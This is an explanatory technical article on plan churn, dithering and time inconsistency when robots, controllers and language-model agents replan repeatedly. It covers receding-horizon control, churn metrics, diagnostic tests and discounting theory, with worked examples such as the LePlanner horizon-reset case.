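# Plan churn, dithering and time inconsistency when plans are repeatedly remade

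## How repeated replanning works and how it goes wrong

Replanning means computing a new plan while an earlier one is still under way. Robots, chemical plants, factories, organizations and software agents all do it, because without it a plan soon becomes outdated. But a system that replans often can switch back and forth between options, put off its goal or become hard for people to predict, even when each plan it computes is good.

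For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between two corridors of almost equal length that lead to the same door. Its software computes the shortest route from its current position ten times a second. In one cycle the left corridor appears slightly shorter, so the robot starts down it. A moment later, a new sensor reading shifts the estimate, the right corridor appears shorter, and the robot turns back. Each choice is correct given the information available at the time, but changing direction delays the delivery.

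Real robots do this. stu00608 (2022), a user of the ROS Answers forum, described one whose planner and controller both ran at 10 Hz and which got stuck at an intersection between two symmetric paths. In *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, a maintainer of Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, called the fault a consistent issue, most common just after the robot receives its goal, and reported running into it at multiple organizations. The trigger can be tiny. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, lists rounding errors, the order in which a search algorithm stores equally good candidates, and a slight drift in the weight given to risk as the battery runs down. Any one of these can settle the choice, but only when two options nearly tie.

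The journey goes badly because the route planner compares only distances and leaves out what is lost by stopping and turning. This loss is a switching cost, which is the cost of changing an action or plan, apart from how good either option is. Switching costs can include reduced safety. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that moves among pedestrians and must choose which side to pass each one on. The paper warns that frequent switching between ways round can lead to collisions, even if the robot takes the lowest-cost trajectory available every time.

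### The receding-horizon loop

Most systems of this kind run some version of one loop. Engineers call it receding-horizon control or model predictive control (MPC), and Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets it out in four steps, which in slightly more general form are:

1. Measure, and estimate the present state of the system and its surroundings.
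2. Plan the next $N$ steps from that state.
3. Execute the first $m$ steps of the plan.
4. Measure again, move the window forward and repeat.

The planning horizon $N$ is how far ahead the system plans. The commitment length $m$ is how many steps it executes before it may replan. Standard MPC uses $m = 1$, so it computes a whole sequence, executes only the first step, and then computes a new sequence. With a larger $m$, the system incorporates new information less often.

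Step 2 is an optimization problem. In its basic form the planner at time $k$ solves

$$\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}} \; \Phi(x_{N|k}) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_{i|k},u_{i|k})$$

subject to

$$x_{0|k}=\hat{x}_k,\qquad x_{i+1|k}=f(x_{i|k},u_{i|k}),\qquad x_{i|k}\in\mathcal{X},\qquad u_{i|k}\in\mathcal{U}.$$

Here $x$ is the state (for the robot, its position, heading and speed) and $u$ is the input (its steering and motor commands). The state that the plan made at time $k$ predicts for $i$ steps later is $x_{i|k}$, and $\hat{x}_k$ is the estimate of the state at time $k$. The model $f$ gives the next state from the present state and input. The stage cost $\ell$ measures what one step uses, for instance time or energy, and the terminal cost $\Phi$ accounts for everything after the last planned step. The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the permitted states and inputs, given limits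 such as walls and motor power. A planner that computes the whole route to the door fits the same scheme, except that its $N$ shrinks as the robot gets closer.

The planner needs the later inputs in the sequence, $u_{1|k}$ onwards, to evaluate the first step, but standard MPC never executes them as they stand. Lee calls them predictions and says they are "not commitments to future actions". Much of the trouble with repeated replanning comes from people and machines that treat them as commitments anyway.

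The loop can also fail without any wavering. In a small example of Lee's, an error $x$ grows by a factor $a>1$ at each step unless an input $u$ corrects it: $x_{k+1}=ax_k+u_k$. The controller looks one step ahead and minimizes $\tfrac12 qx_k^2+\tfrac12 ru_k^2$, where $q$ and $r$ are positive weights. No choice of $u_k$ can alter the present error $x_k$, so the controller chooses zero input at every step. With $a=1.1$, the error reaches about 2.6 times its original size after ten steps, even though the controller solves each problem exactly. Replanning faster would not help, but adding a terminal penalty on the next state, $\tfrac12 s x_{k+1}^2$, makes the error shrink as long as $s>r(a-1)$.

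### Why replan at all

Given these hazards, one might prefer to plan once and carry the plan out. There are three reasons why people seldom do.

The models used for planning are inaccurate. A robot may carry a heavier load than its model assumes, or its motors may respond late, and these errors accumulate if nobody corrects the plan. Replanning from a new measurement restarts the prediction from the actual state.

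The world also changes, or turns out to differ from what the planner assumed. *Revisiting Replanning from Scratch* (Sabbadini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that know only the obstacles within sensor range and treat everything beyond as free space. Such a robot's first plan will often run through a wall it hasn't detected yet.

The third reason is that a problem can be too large to optimize in full without delaying the start. *An Optimization-Based Receding Horizon Trajectory Planning Algorithm* (Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for planning the manoeuvres of a truck with a trailer among obstacles. The method first finds a rough but drivable trajectory, then improves it one window at a time while the truck is moving.

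Replanning has limits even where all three reasons apply. Lee gives the example of a cart that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², so it needs at least 0.25 m to stop. If only 0.15 m of clearance remains, no new plan can stop it within that distance, however quickly the cart replans.

### Four kinds of change

When a plan changes, the change may be one of four quite different things, and they call for different responses.

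A revision is warranted when new information makes another plan better by more than is lost by switching, as when a driver hears that the bridge ahead has closed and takes another road. This can be hard to judge. One contributor to the Nav2 discussion described a robot halfway down an aisle when a person or a pallet loader blocks the way. The robot turns back because a detour is now shorter, then returns to its first route when the aisle clears. The planner correctly calculated that the detour was shorter with the obstacle in place, but it did not account for the chance that the obstacle would soon move. Another contributor's robot left a blocked corridor, lost sight of the obstacle and then planned a route back into the same corridor.

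Plan churn is frequent rewriting that brings little or no improvement. Howard illustrates it with a grid in which the costs of three cells near the start jitter by about one percent at every tick. A controller that replans at every tick keeps rewriting its first three steps, while the total cost of the journey hardly changes. Howard compares this to a person who paces back and forth before leaving home. Churn can be invisible, since a planner can rewrite the far end of a route many times before the robot gets there. Dithering is churn that shows as back-and-forth between options and slows or stops progress, as with the robot at the two corridors. The next section explains how to count both.

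Chattering is very fast switching of a control signal around a threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on just below 20 °C and off just above it will switch continually once the room is near 20 °C. It reacts without a plan each time the temperature reading crosses the threshold, and then the reaction or a little sensor noise pushes the reading back across.

In time inconsistency, a later self or a later planning round rejects the earlier plan even though events have gone exactly as foreseen. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) retells a story by the economist George Akerlof about someone who must post a package within a few days. Posting it takes some effort, and each day of delay makes the outcome worse, so the best plan is to post it at once. But the person puts it off until one of the last few days, because each morning the effort of going that day seems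 greater than it did in advance, and the next day seems a better time to go.

Machines can also procrastinate, without any human weakness, because their planning horizon moves each time they replan. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller whose objective scores only how close the plan comes to the goal after a fixed number of action blocks. Each plan therefore reaches the goal at its deadline, and each replan moves the deadline back, so the controller can approach the goal indefinitely without reaching it. The paper calls this horizon-reset procrastination. Even when the goal was one block away, the plans took five blocks to reach it. Rewarding plans for reaching the goal as early as possible and staying there removed the delay. Similarly, *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows that an investor who always looks a fixed distance ahead will not, in general,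 make time-consistent decisions, even in a simple investment problem.

The difference affects how to repair such a system. A filter that steadies the sensor readings may well stop churn, but it would not help the controller in *LePlanner*, whose progress towards the goal can look smooth.

### Stale plans and wasted work

Keeping a plan too long lets it go out of date as the world changes, but dropping it too readily wastes the work already done. The metres the robot has driven down one corridor are useful only because they leave fewer to drive, and it loses that advantage if it turns round. *PLGRIM* (2021), on robots that explore unknown terrain, calls the two sides of this trade-off consistency and resiliency. Consistency avoids needless rotations and back-and-forth motion in normal operation, while resiliency lets the robot respond to an unforeseen hazard.

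*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested how often agents built from large language models should replan. The researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to write a new plan every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. They ran the agents in a survival game and in a graph-search task where the agent sees only nearby nodes. Performance in both peaked at intermediate frequencies. In the graph task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most and succeeded less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. The agent that never planned also backtracked a good deal.

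*PilotRL* (2025) found the reverse. With a smaller Llama model trained for the purpose, replanning at every step gave the best results. Replanning every five steps cut the success rate by 14.96%, which the paper attributes to outdated plans. *PilotRL* itself replans at every step, so the comparison may favor that schedule.

The two results are probably compatible. Paglieri and colleagues write the harm from unstable replanning as

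$$C_{\text{noise}} = k_{\text{noise}}\, f_p\,(1-\bar{Q}_p),$$

where $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans and $k_{\text{noise}}$ is a constant. They offer this as a concept and did not fit it to data, but it captures something important: frequent replanning does most damage when the plans are poor. A model trained to plan well could then afford to do it more often.

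Sabbadini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robot motion. They argue that a robot can discard its old plan at each round and still behave consistently, provided every new plan is close to optimal. They attribute needless backtracking and changes of route to poor plans. In their simulations, a planner of this kind, with no memory of its previous plan, found shorter median routes than its rivals, including one designed to reuse old plans. However, their simulated obstacles stay where they are, and the robot remembers every obstacle it has detected. The robot at the two corridors has to work with changing estimates of their lengths. Even if every plan is optimal, it will turn round if those estimates shift by more than the difference between the two lengths. At ten plans a second, it moves only a few centimetres between plans, which is too little to make the corridor it has started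 down clearly the shorter route.

People often set the replanning interval by feel. The Nav2 maintainer proposed replanning every 15 seconds, plus a check that the current path was still clear, and admitted that the number was more or less arbitrary. One user wanted 5 seconds, and the developers settled on 10 after some simulation. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes a main default behavior tree that still replans once a second. Near the goal, however, it keeps any path that remains valid, because replanning there tends to make the robot loop needlessly.

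Replanning at fixed intervals is crude because the timing doesn't depend on whether anything has happened. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) has an agent replan when its partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. This earned about as much reward as replanning every ten steps, with far fewer replans, although some cruder triggers did better in individual settings.

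### The families of remedy

- Longer commitment lets the system execute more of each plan before it may reconsider, as in Nav2's *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid*, which waits for an invalid path, a new goal or ten seconds without a new path.
- A penalty for change adds a cost to the planner's objective whenever the new inputs differ from the old ones; control engineers call this move suppression.
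- A switching margin, or hysteresis, keeps the current choice until a rival beats it by a set amount, which de Groot and colleagues achieve by giving the previous trajectory a discount on its cost.
- A minimum dwell time forbids a second switch until a set period has passed since the first.
- A frozen schedule fixes the near part of the plan, where people have already ordered materials or assigned staff, and leaves the later part open.
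- Continuity between successive plans makes each new plan join on to the old one, and Bergman and colleagues prove that with the old plan as a fallback the total planned cost never rises from one replan to the next.

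## Measuring plan churn

Before choosing a remedy, an engineer needs to know how often the plan changes and whether the changes help. This requires a log with one entry per planning cycle and one per executed step. Each planning entry should record the planner's inputs, the new plan and its predicted cost, the cost of the best rival plan, and the cost of the current plan recalculated from the same inputs. Each step entry needs only the action and the resulting position. An engineer who logs only the adopted plans can count the changes but can't tell whether a change was worth making.

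### What to compute

The most direct measure of churn is the share of a plan's opening steps that a replan rewrites. It uses the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of single-step insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. If $a$ and $b$ are the first $K$ steps of the current plan and the new one, the score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{edit}}(a,b)}{K},$$

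which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete rewrite.

Suppose a robot on a grid plans the route R R U U R, where R is a move right and U a move up. One cycle later its plan is U R R U R. Turning the first plan into the second takes at least two edits, such as adding a U at the front and deleting one of the two adjacent Us. The edit distance is therefore 2, and dividing it by the plan's five moves gives a score of 0.4. Both routes contain three moves right and two up, so they end at the same cell after the same number of moves. Unless some cells are harder to cross than others, the new plan is no better than the old one.

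The comparison has to match steps by time. If the robot executes the first R of its original plan and keeps the rest, comparing the first four steps of the old plan, R R U U, with the first four of the new one, R U U R, gives a score of 0.5 although the planner changed nothing. Dropping the executed step before comparing gives the correct score of 0. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) applies the same principle to movement forecasts by comparing two successive forecasts of the same future moment.

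The score also depends on the number of steps compared, since two edits score 0.4 in a five-step plan but 0.04 in a fifty-step one. Howard divides by plan length in one place, compares only the first few steps in another, and counts changes per episode elsewhere, so scores with the same name may not be comparable.

Vehicles plan in coordinates rather than discrete moves. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) converts successive driving plans to shared coordinates and measures the gap between them in metres over the period both plans cover. On this metric, *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports gaps of 1.04 m for 4-second plans and 1.60 m for 6-second plans. The schedule instability index is the counterpart for factory production plans.

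Four other measures pick up what the rewritten share misses:

- The first-action flip rate is the fraction of planning cycles in which the new plan's first action differs from what the current plan had scheduled for that moment. A planned turn at a corner doesn't count as a flip.
- The planning ratio is the number of planning cycles divided by the number of executed steps. Its normal value depends on the design, so the warning sign is a rise above that value.
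- Progress per step is $(d_0-d_H)/H$, where $d_0$ is the distance to the goal at the start of a window of $H$ steps and $d_H$ the distance at the end. It should use distance along a passable route, because a necessary detour can lead away from the goal in a straight line. For a robot that may be standing still, $H$ should count planning cycles.
- A loop detector keeps a list of recent positions and looks for short repeating patterns such as A B A B. Howard flags cycles of up to three positions that persist while the robot makes little progress.

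Repetition can be legitimate, however. *M-Plan* (2026) gives hints to language-model agents that seem stuck. In household and shopping tasks, any repeated action in the history triggers a hint. In formal planning puzzles, where a solution may need the same action more than once, a valid action triggers a hint only if it repeats the action immediately before it.

Sometimes the quantity of interest is a single number, such as the robot's predicted arrival time. Weather forecasters have a measure for this, the Flip-Flop Index, which Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, extend to wind directions. For $n$ successive forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ of the same event, the basic index is

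$$\frac{1}{n-2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|f_i-f_{i+1}|-(\max f-\min f)\right].$$

The sum is the total movement, and the subtracted range is the movement that a steady drift would need anyway. *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for the forecasting software package scores, uses the example temperatures 21, 23, 18, 20, 26, 25 and 28. The changes add up to 19 and the range is 10, so the index is 9/5, or 1.8 degrees. The series 21, 23, 23, 24, 25, 26, 28 starts and ends at the same values but scores 0 because it never reverses direction. An arrival time that slips steadily later would also score 0. That is right for a measure of wavering, but it means the index can't detect procrastination.

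### Howard's catalogue of failures

In October 2025 Howard described fourteen ways a robot on a grid can behave badly while following its own logic, and gave a detector for each. Five of them are directly relevant to repeated replanning. In the table, a near-tie means the second-best plan costs at most about 1–3% more than the best.

| Failure | What the robot does | What sets off the detector |
|---|---|---|
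| Flip-flop | Alternates its first step between two routes while the world stays the same | At least two of: frequent first-step changes during a near-tie; an A B A B pattern; large rewrites for negligible gain; slow progress despite frequent replanning |
| Plan churn | Keeps rewriting its opening steps | Many replans and a large rewritten share, with almost no change in predicted cost |
| Paralysis | Keeps planning but takes no step | Many planning cycles, no moves, no new observations, and waiting that looks about as cheap as moving |
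| Corridor thrashing | Switches between two long passages near their entrances | Frequent changes of corridor during a near-tie, with little distance covered down either |
| Short-sighted ping-pong | Turns round whenever it sees slightly more of the map | Frequent reversals, mostly just after new observations, with little new ground seen |

The detectors combine several signs because each is ambiguous alone. When a robot finds a locked door and rewrites its whole route, the rewritten share is high, but the predicted cost also changes a lot, so the churn detector does not flag churn.

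Howard finds three conditions behind most of the cases:

1. Two or more plans nearly tie.
2. The robot replans often and has little or no commitment to its current plan.
3. Either the robot sees only part of its surroundings, or the weights in its objective drift with its own state, such as its battery level.

Howard illustrates each of the five failures in the table on a small grid and explains how it would arise, but reports no detection rates or false alarms. The only simulation concerns a different fault, which Howard calls a phobia. A robot searches a 10 × 10 grid for food, some of it poisonous, and remembers the cells where it had a bad experience. In one logged journey it took 12 moves to reach food that a more direct route would have reached in 10, and bad memories accounted for about 40% of the predicted cost of the route it chose. The robot took its detours without any flip-flopping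 or churn, and Howard concedes that the set-up was too predictable to provoke all the other failures. Howard also proposes a program that would evolve maps to bring out a robot's worst behaviour, but gives no results from it. Anyone who adopts the detectors will have to set the thresholds using data from their own system.

### Telling churn from useful revision

A robot may change its plan because it has learned something or because of noise, and the share of the plan that changes can be the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, an engineer can save everything the planner reads at one moment, including the map, position estimate, goal, cost weights, current plan and clock. The planner then computes perhaps 100 plans from copies of this snapshot, and the robot executes none of them. Because the inputs are identical, any difference among the plans is noise from the planner itself.

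The baseline is the average share of opening steps that differ across all pairs of plans made from the same frozen snapshot. If live replans rewrite 40% of the opening steps and frozen replans rewrite 35%, new information probably explains little of the churn. If the frozen plans are all identical, the live changes must come from changes in the inputs, which could be real news or sensor noise. Repeating the test with typical sensor errors added to the snapshot shows how much churn sensor noise alone can cause. The snapshots should include places where routes nearly tie, since a planner may look steady everywhere else.

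The noise can be large for agents built on language models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on four models on 200 questions, repeating each question ten times with identical inputs. The agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Mehta repeated whole runs rather than replans from the middle of a run, and used a setting that makes the models' word choice partly random.

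Runs still vary with that randomness turned off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off for every model that allowed it, and they attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors and server load. They ran 15 models five times on each task and measured the difference between action sequences as edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order much more, so a measure that only counts actions would miss much of the variation.

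The engineer must also decide what counts as the same step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the names of the tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them. If only the names are compared, two plans that each call a payment tool once are identical, even if the payments would go to different people.

A handful of repeats gives only a rough estimate of a plan's probability. The observed frequency of any given plan in $k$ independent repeats is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2k)}$ of its true probability with at least 95% confidence, by a standard bound that Mehta also uses. This margin is 0.43 for ten repeats and 0.14 for a hundred.

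Even a change that reflects real information may not be worth making. For each change, the engineer should compare the predicted gain with the loss caused by switching. The predicted gain is how much better the new plan is predicted to do than the current one, with both predictions made from the latest inputs. Suppose the robot at the two corridors is predicted to take 40.0 seconds by the left one, its current route, and 39.5 by the right, but its planner ignores the 3 seconds it takes to turn round. Switching has a predicted gain of 0.5 seconds but actually loses 2.5. If others rely on the plan, the loss also includes the adjustments they have to make. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) represents these adjustments by a fixed penalty for every action that appears in only one of the two plans.

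Predicted gains also tend to be too high, because a planner that picks the lowest estimate favours options whose estimates are too low. Suppose two routes take the same time, and each new estimate of their travel times has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 second. When the other route looks faster, it looks faster by about 1.1 seconds on average, although switching saves no time. Adding up the predicted gains in the log would make this planner seem to save time with every switch.

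Engineers can avoid this problem by rerunning the journey in simulation with the old plan. Starting from a saved state, they simulate the journey twice with the same later events, once with the plan change and once without it, and compare the actual costs. In the run without the change, the robot should still drop the old plan if it becomes unsafe or impossible. Tewari recommends occasional, similar "paired audits" for AI agents, which both repair the old plan and replan from scratch after the same disruption. Tewari checked the underlying theory numerically but did not run such audits on agents. The rerun's accuracy also depends on how well the simulator reproduces the way other people and machines would have reacted to the plan that the robot dropped.

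If a planner reports probabilities, we can also test it without rerunning it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a rational updater's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as its uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of squared changes in the probability $p$, and uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. A robot that starts with a 50% belief that a corridor is clear and ends up certain has reduced its uncertainty by 0.25. Over many such journeys, its total movement per journey should also average 0.25. A swing in belief from 0.3 to 0.7 and back adds 0.32. One journey is not enough to judge the robot, but an average well above 0.25 would show that it reacts too strongly to weak evidence.

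### Steady plans can still be bad

A low churn score does not mean a plan is good, since a robot that heads for a wall and never reconsiders scores zero. Mehta found a similar problem in language-model agents, which were consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of tasks, depending on the model. Consistency was still informative, as agents were right on 82–87% of the tasks where they used at most two different action sequences, against 41–65% where they used four or more. But a consistency check would miss most of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, because it was consistent in 61% of them. Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, was consistent in only 25% of its errors.

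Results from driving are also mixed. In scenes with turns, Song and colleagues' planner reduced the disagreement between successive six-second plans by about a third and the collision rate by 26%, compared with an earlier planner. But it also has a memory of earlier scenes and is trained to cope with noisy perception, so the steadier plans may not explain the drop in collisions. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), expanded training raised a planner's overall driving score on a difficult test from 50.80 to 56.13, while a measure of consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in simulated continuations of the test scenes.

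The effect of unsteady forecasts also depends on the part of the system that uses them. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) fed forecasts of other road users' movements to two planners and found only a weak correlation between the forecasts' consistency and driving performance. *Closing the Loop* (2025) found that consistency mattered more for one planner than for another. The second planner prepares for several possible futures at once, so it may even benefit from varied forecasts.

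Plans need more revision in some environments than in others. Griffiths and colleagues found that wind forecasts in northern Australia flip-flopped more in summer than in winter, which they attribute to the less stable summer climate rather than a difference in skill. Similarly, a robot in a busy warehouse may have good reason to change its plan more often than one in an empty corridor. To compare two planners fairly, an engineer should run both through the same situations and report journey times and collisions alongside the churn scores.

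## Finding out why the plan keeps changing

Churn scores measure how much a plan changes but don't identify the cause. Knowing when a plan should not change at all helps to find it. Bellman (1954) answered this in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* with the principle of optimality: after the first decision of an optimal plan, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting state.

Suppose the quickest route from a loading bay to a door runs past a lift. The part from the lift onwards must then be the quickest route from the lift to the door. If there were a quicker one, joining it to the first part would give a quicker route from the loading bay. Bellman writes the principle as

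$$f_N(p)=\max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p)),$$

where $p$ is the present state, $T_k(p)$ is the state after decision $k$, and $f_N(p)$ is the best result obtainable with $N$ decisions left. After one decision, the planner faces a problem with $N-1$ decisions, which it has already solved as part of the first.

The rest of the old plan remains optimal if the objective stays fixed, the model is correct, the planner finds the true optimum and nothing unexpected happens. When a plan changes, the cause must be new information, an objective that changes as time passes, or noise that switches the planner between nearly equal plans.

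### A test for each cause

The frozen-snapshot test from the previous section shows whether noise alone can change the plan. The engineer should also compare the predicted costs of the two best plans. If the gap is smaller than the usual error in those predictions, the plans are nearly tied. A robot whose travel-time estimates are often off by a second can't reliably rank two routes that differ by half a second.

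To test whether the passage of time alone changes the plan, the engineer can simulate a step that goes exactly as planned. The engineer runs the first step of the current plan in the planner's own model, gives the planner the resulting state, and moves the clock forward one step. Everything else stays the same, including any random seed. By Bellman's principle, the rest of the old plan should still be optimal. If the planner picks a different plan, the engineer scores both plans with the objective as it stood before the step, and again with the objective as it stands afterwards.

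| Result | Cause |
|---|---|
| The two plans score about the same both times | Near tie |
| The new plan scores better both times | The earlier search missed a better plan |
| The old plan scores better with the earlier objective, the new plan with the later one | The objective moved |

With a receding horizon, the later objective covers one more step, so the engineer first has to add the best available step to the end of the old plan.

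If neither test reproduces a change, new information probably caused it. To find out which information, the engineer can start from the older snapshot and replace one input at a time with its newer value: first the map, then the position estimate, then the goal. If no single replacement changes the plan, a combination may. A change caused by a newly detected wall is a sensible revision. But if the robot ends every step 5 cm short of its predicted position, the change comes from an error in the model, and correcting the model will remove the need to replan. A delay in the feedback loop can produce similar errors, because the planner starts from an outdated state.

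New information doesn't have to change a plan that already allows for it. A driver who plans to cross a bridge unless it is closed is still following that plan if they find the bridge closed and turn off. Bellman's policies work this way, since they specify a decision for each state rather than a fixed list of steps.

### When the objective moves with the clock

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over time. If the importance of a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, the person will generally abandon the plan when free to reconsider it, even if nothing unexpected happens. For example, someone who looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday gives that date the same importance whenever they think about it, but someone who cares less about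 the champagne because it is months away will care more as the date approaches.

Strotz proved that such a person will keep to the plan only if they discount the future at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so they still divide the goods between those years as planned.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a more general condition, which an engineer can check by reading the objective. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that a plan made at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. Plans are time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

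$$d_t^k=\alpha_k d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

As time passes, the remaining weights may all scale by the same factor, but their ratios must not change. A controller that counts only the next $H$ steps violates this condition, because a reward just beyond its horizon has no weight now and full weight one step later. Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper bound on the loss from violating the condition. The bound gets smaller as the violation does, so rounding errors in a discount factor are not a serious concern.

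Large departures can be disastrous. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always sees a larger reward at the next step, so it plans to wait once and then collect. It makes the same plan at every step and never collects anything. An agent that discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 per step would collect 3/4 at the third step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) traces time inconsistency in general to agents wrongly predicting their own later actions, as the first agent does here. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think they seldom suffer badly, presumably because few games reward waiting like this.

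*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) describes human impatience with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives today and the periods after it the weights $1, \beta\delta, \beta\delta^2, \beta\delta^3,\dots$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Here $\delta$ is an ordinary constant discount, and $\beta$ is an extra reduction that applies equally to everything after today. Today, the day after tomorrow has $\delta$ times the weight of tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, that ratio falls to $\beta\delta$, so the plan may change.

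Suppose that $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=1$, and that a task takes effort valued at $-6$ on the day a person does it and brings a benefit valued at $10$ the day after. Doing it today is worth $-6+0.5\times10=-1$, while doing it tomorrow is worth $0.5\times(-6+10)=2$, so the person puts it off. The calculation is the same every day, so they never do the task, even though the benefit outweighs the effort.

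Recognizing the problem doesn't solve it here. Strotz recommends that people who cannot bind themselves adopt "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those they will follow. Someone who knows they will refuse the task every morning has only two such plans, doing it now for $-1$ or never doing it for 0, so they will choose never to do it.

A plan can also become inconsistent without any change in the weights, because other people respond to what they expect. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build flood defences there, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the defences.

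The government's best plan at the outset is to refuse protection, because expecting refusal keeps people off the flood plain. By the time it has to decide about the dams, people have already chosen where to live, so a fresh calculation leaves out the deterrent effect that justified refusing. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even if the government considers the whole future each time it decides. Bellman's principle doesn't guarantee that the original plan stays optimal, because it assumes that the present state depends only on what has already happened, and not on what people expect to happen next. The same problem arises in Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, where a policymaker who chooses the best policy afresh in each period ends up with more inflation than one who must keep prices stable, and with no less unemployment.

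Checking the weights in an objective would not reveal this problem. An engineer also has to ask whether any later step is in the plan partly to influence what people do beforehand.

### How a controller keeps deferring arrival

The controller in *LePlanner* that kept putting off its goal had no such expectations to manage. The researchers trained it on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher must move a T-shaped object to a target position. It planned five blocks of five actions each, and its training objective mainly rewarded closeness to the goal at the end of the fifth block. The controller succeeded in 88% of 50 test runs when it executed all five blocks before replanning, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block, although more frequent feedback should normally help.

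The researchers first ruled out six other explanations. The pattern was the same with different random seeds and in a separate test based on the simulator's true state. The controller wasn't short of time either, since its success rate was 50%, 48% and 50% with limits of 50, 100 and 200 actions.

They then looked at what the plans predicted. The table compares two plans for a goal that the controller could reach in one block. The distances are measured in the controller's learned representation of the scene, so they have no physical unit.

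| Plan | Predicted distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Defers arrival | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.1056 |
| Arrives and stays | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.0221 |

The two plans score the same under the original loss, and both would reach the goal if the controller executed them in full. Deferring arrival does harm only when the controller replans before finishing the plan, because replanning resets the deadline.

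The new loss uses the fact that each training goal comes from a recorded run, so the training program knows how many blocks away it was. If the goal was $q$ blocks away and the plan has $H$ blocks, the loss is

$$d_q+\lambda_h\,\frac{1}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H}d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the predicted distance after block $j$. The first term rewards arriving on time, and the second rewards staying there, with weight $\lambda_h=0.5$. If $q=H$, the second term is zero.

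To describe the effect of repeated replanning, the researchers fitted a simple recursion to the distance from the goal at successive replans:

$$D'=cD+b.$$

Here $D$ is the distance at one replan and $D'$ the distance at the next. Each round removes a fraction $1-c$ of the distance and adds a constant $b$. The distance stops changing when $D'=D$, which gives

$$D^*=\frac{b}{1-c}.$$

For the original controller, $c=0.579$ and $b=0.041$, so the distance settles at about 0.097. From a starting distance of 0.491, the recursion gives 0.123 after five replans and 0.099 after ten. Further replanning makes almost no difference, which fits the finding that a longer time limit did not help. After the fix, $c=0.392$ and $b=0.024$, so the distance settles at about 0.039.

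If the constant $b$ were zero, even the original controller would get arbitrarily close to the goal, because it would remove 42% of the remaining distance each time. Its slow progress would only delay success. The controller stops short because $b$ adds distance each time. The researchers infer from the success rates that 0.097 lies outside the task's 20-pixel tolerance, but they did not measure how their distance converts to pixels.

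With the new loss, the controller succeeded in 94% of runs when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it executed all five, a difference that could be due to chance. Across eleven sets of test tasks, the averages were 94.5% and 87.5%. The whole improvement in success came from measuring arrival at block $q$, and changing the weight on staying made no detectable difference. The original objective also included a smaller penalty for distance along the way. When the researchers removed it and scored only the final distance, success with frequent replanning fell to 18%, which supports their diagnosis.

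*LePlanner* also tested a search planner that uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. On Push-T, it succeeded in 34% of runs when it replanned after every block and in 90% when it executed five blocks before replanning. The paper describes CEM as a good planner of whole sequences that was tested at a horizon that happened to suit it, and does not attribute the gap to deadline reset. Each test goal came from a recorded run, 25 actions after the starting point, which is exactly the length of a five-block plan.

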